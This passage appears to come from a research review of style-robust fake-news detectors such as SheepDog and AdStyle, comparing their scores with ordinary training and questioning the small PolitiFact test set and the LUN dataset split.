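Neither SheepDog nor AdStyle reduced performance on unaltered articles where the results allow a comparison with ordinary training. SheepDog raised RoBERTa's F1 from 87.4 to 88.4 on PolitiFact, from 74.1 to 75.8 on GossipCop and from 82.1 to 93.0 on LUN. AdStyle raised AUC on PolitiFact from 0.936 to 0.946, while UDA, whose copies were not written to vary in tone, reached 0.942. PACT, by contrast, slightly lowered ranking quality on two of the three recommenders that Chen and colleagues tested, perhaps because style affects what readers like but not whether a story is true.

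These results don't rule out a small loss. SheepDog's PolitiFact test has only 90 articles, so each one changes the score by about one percentage point. The restyled copies also give the detector more training data, which could offset any loss from relying less on tone. A fairer comparison would be with a detector trained on the same number of copies, all in the original tone.

The large gain on LUN is also hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues say that its training and test articles come from different publishers, so learning the style of the training publishers doesn't help a detector on the test articles. But they also describe the split as random, which would normally put the same publishers in both sets. LUN contains equal numbers of satirical articles, hoaxes and propaganda pieces, and an exaggerated tone is one of the main signs of satire. Separate scores for the three types would show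 whether the detector got worse at detecting satire despite the overall gain.

A detector that pays less attention to style could help honest writers. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* also cites evidence that detectors mistake genuine news for fake after a language model has paraphrased it. SheepDog and AdStyle both train on machine-written versions of genuine stories as well as fake ones, which should make machine phrasing less useful as a sign of falsehood. A reporter who used a language model to tidy up a true story might then be less likely to have it flagged as fake.
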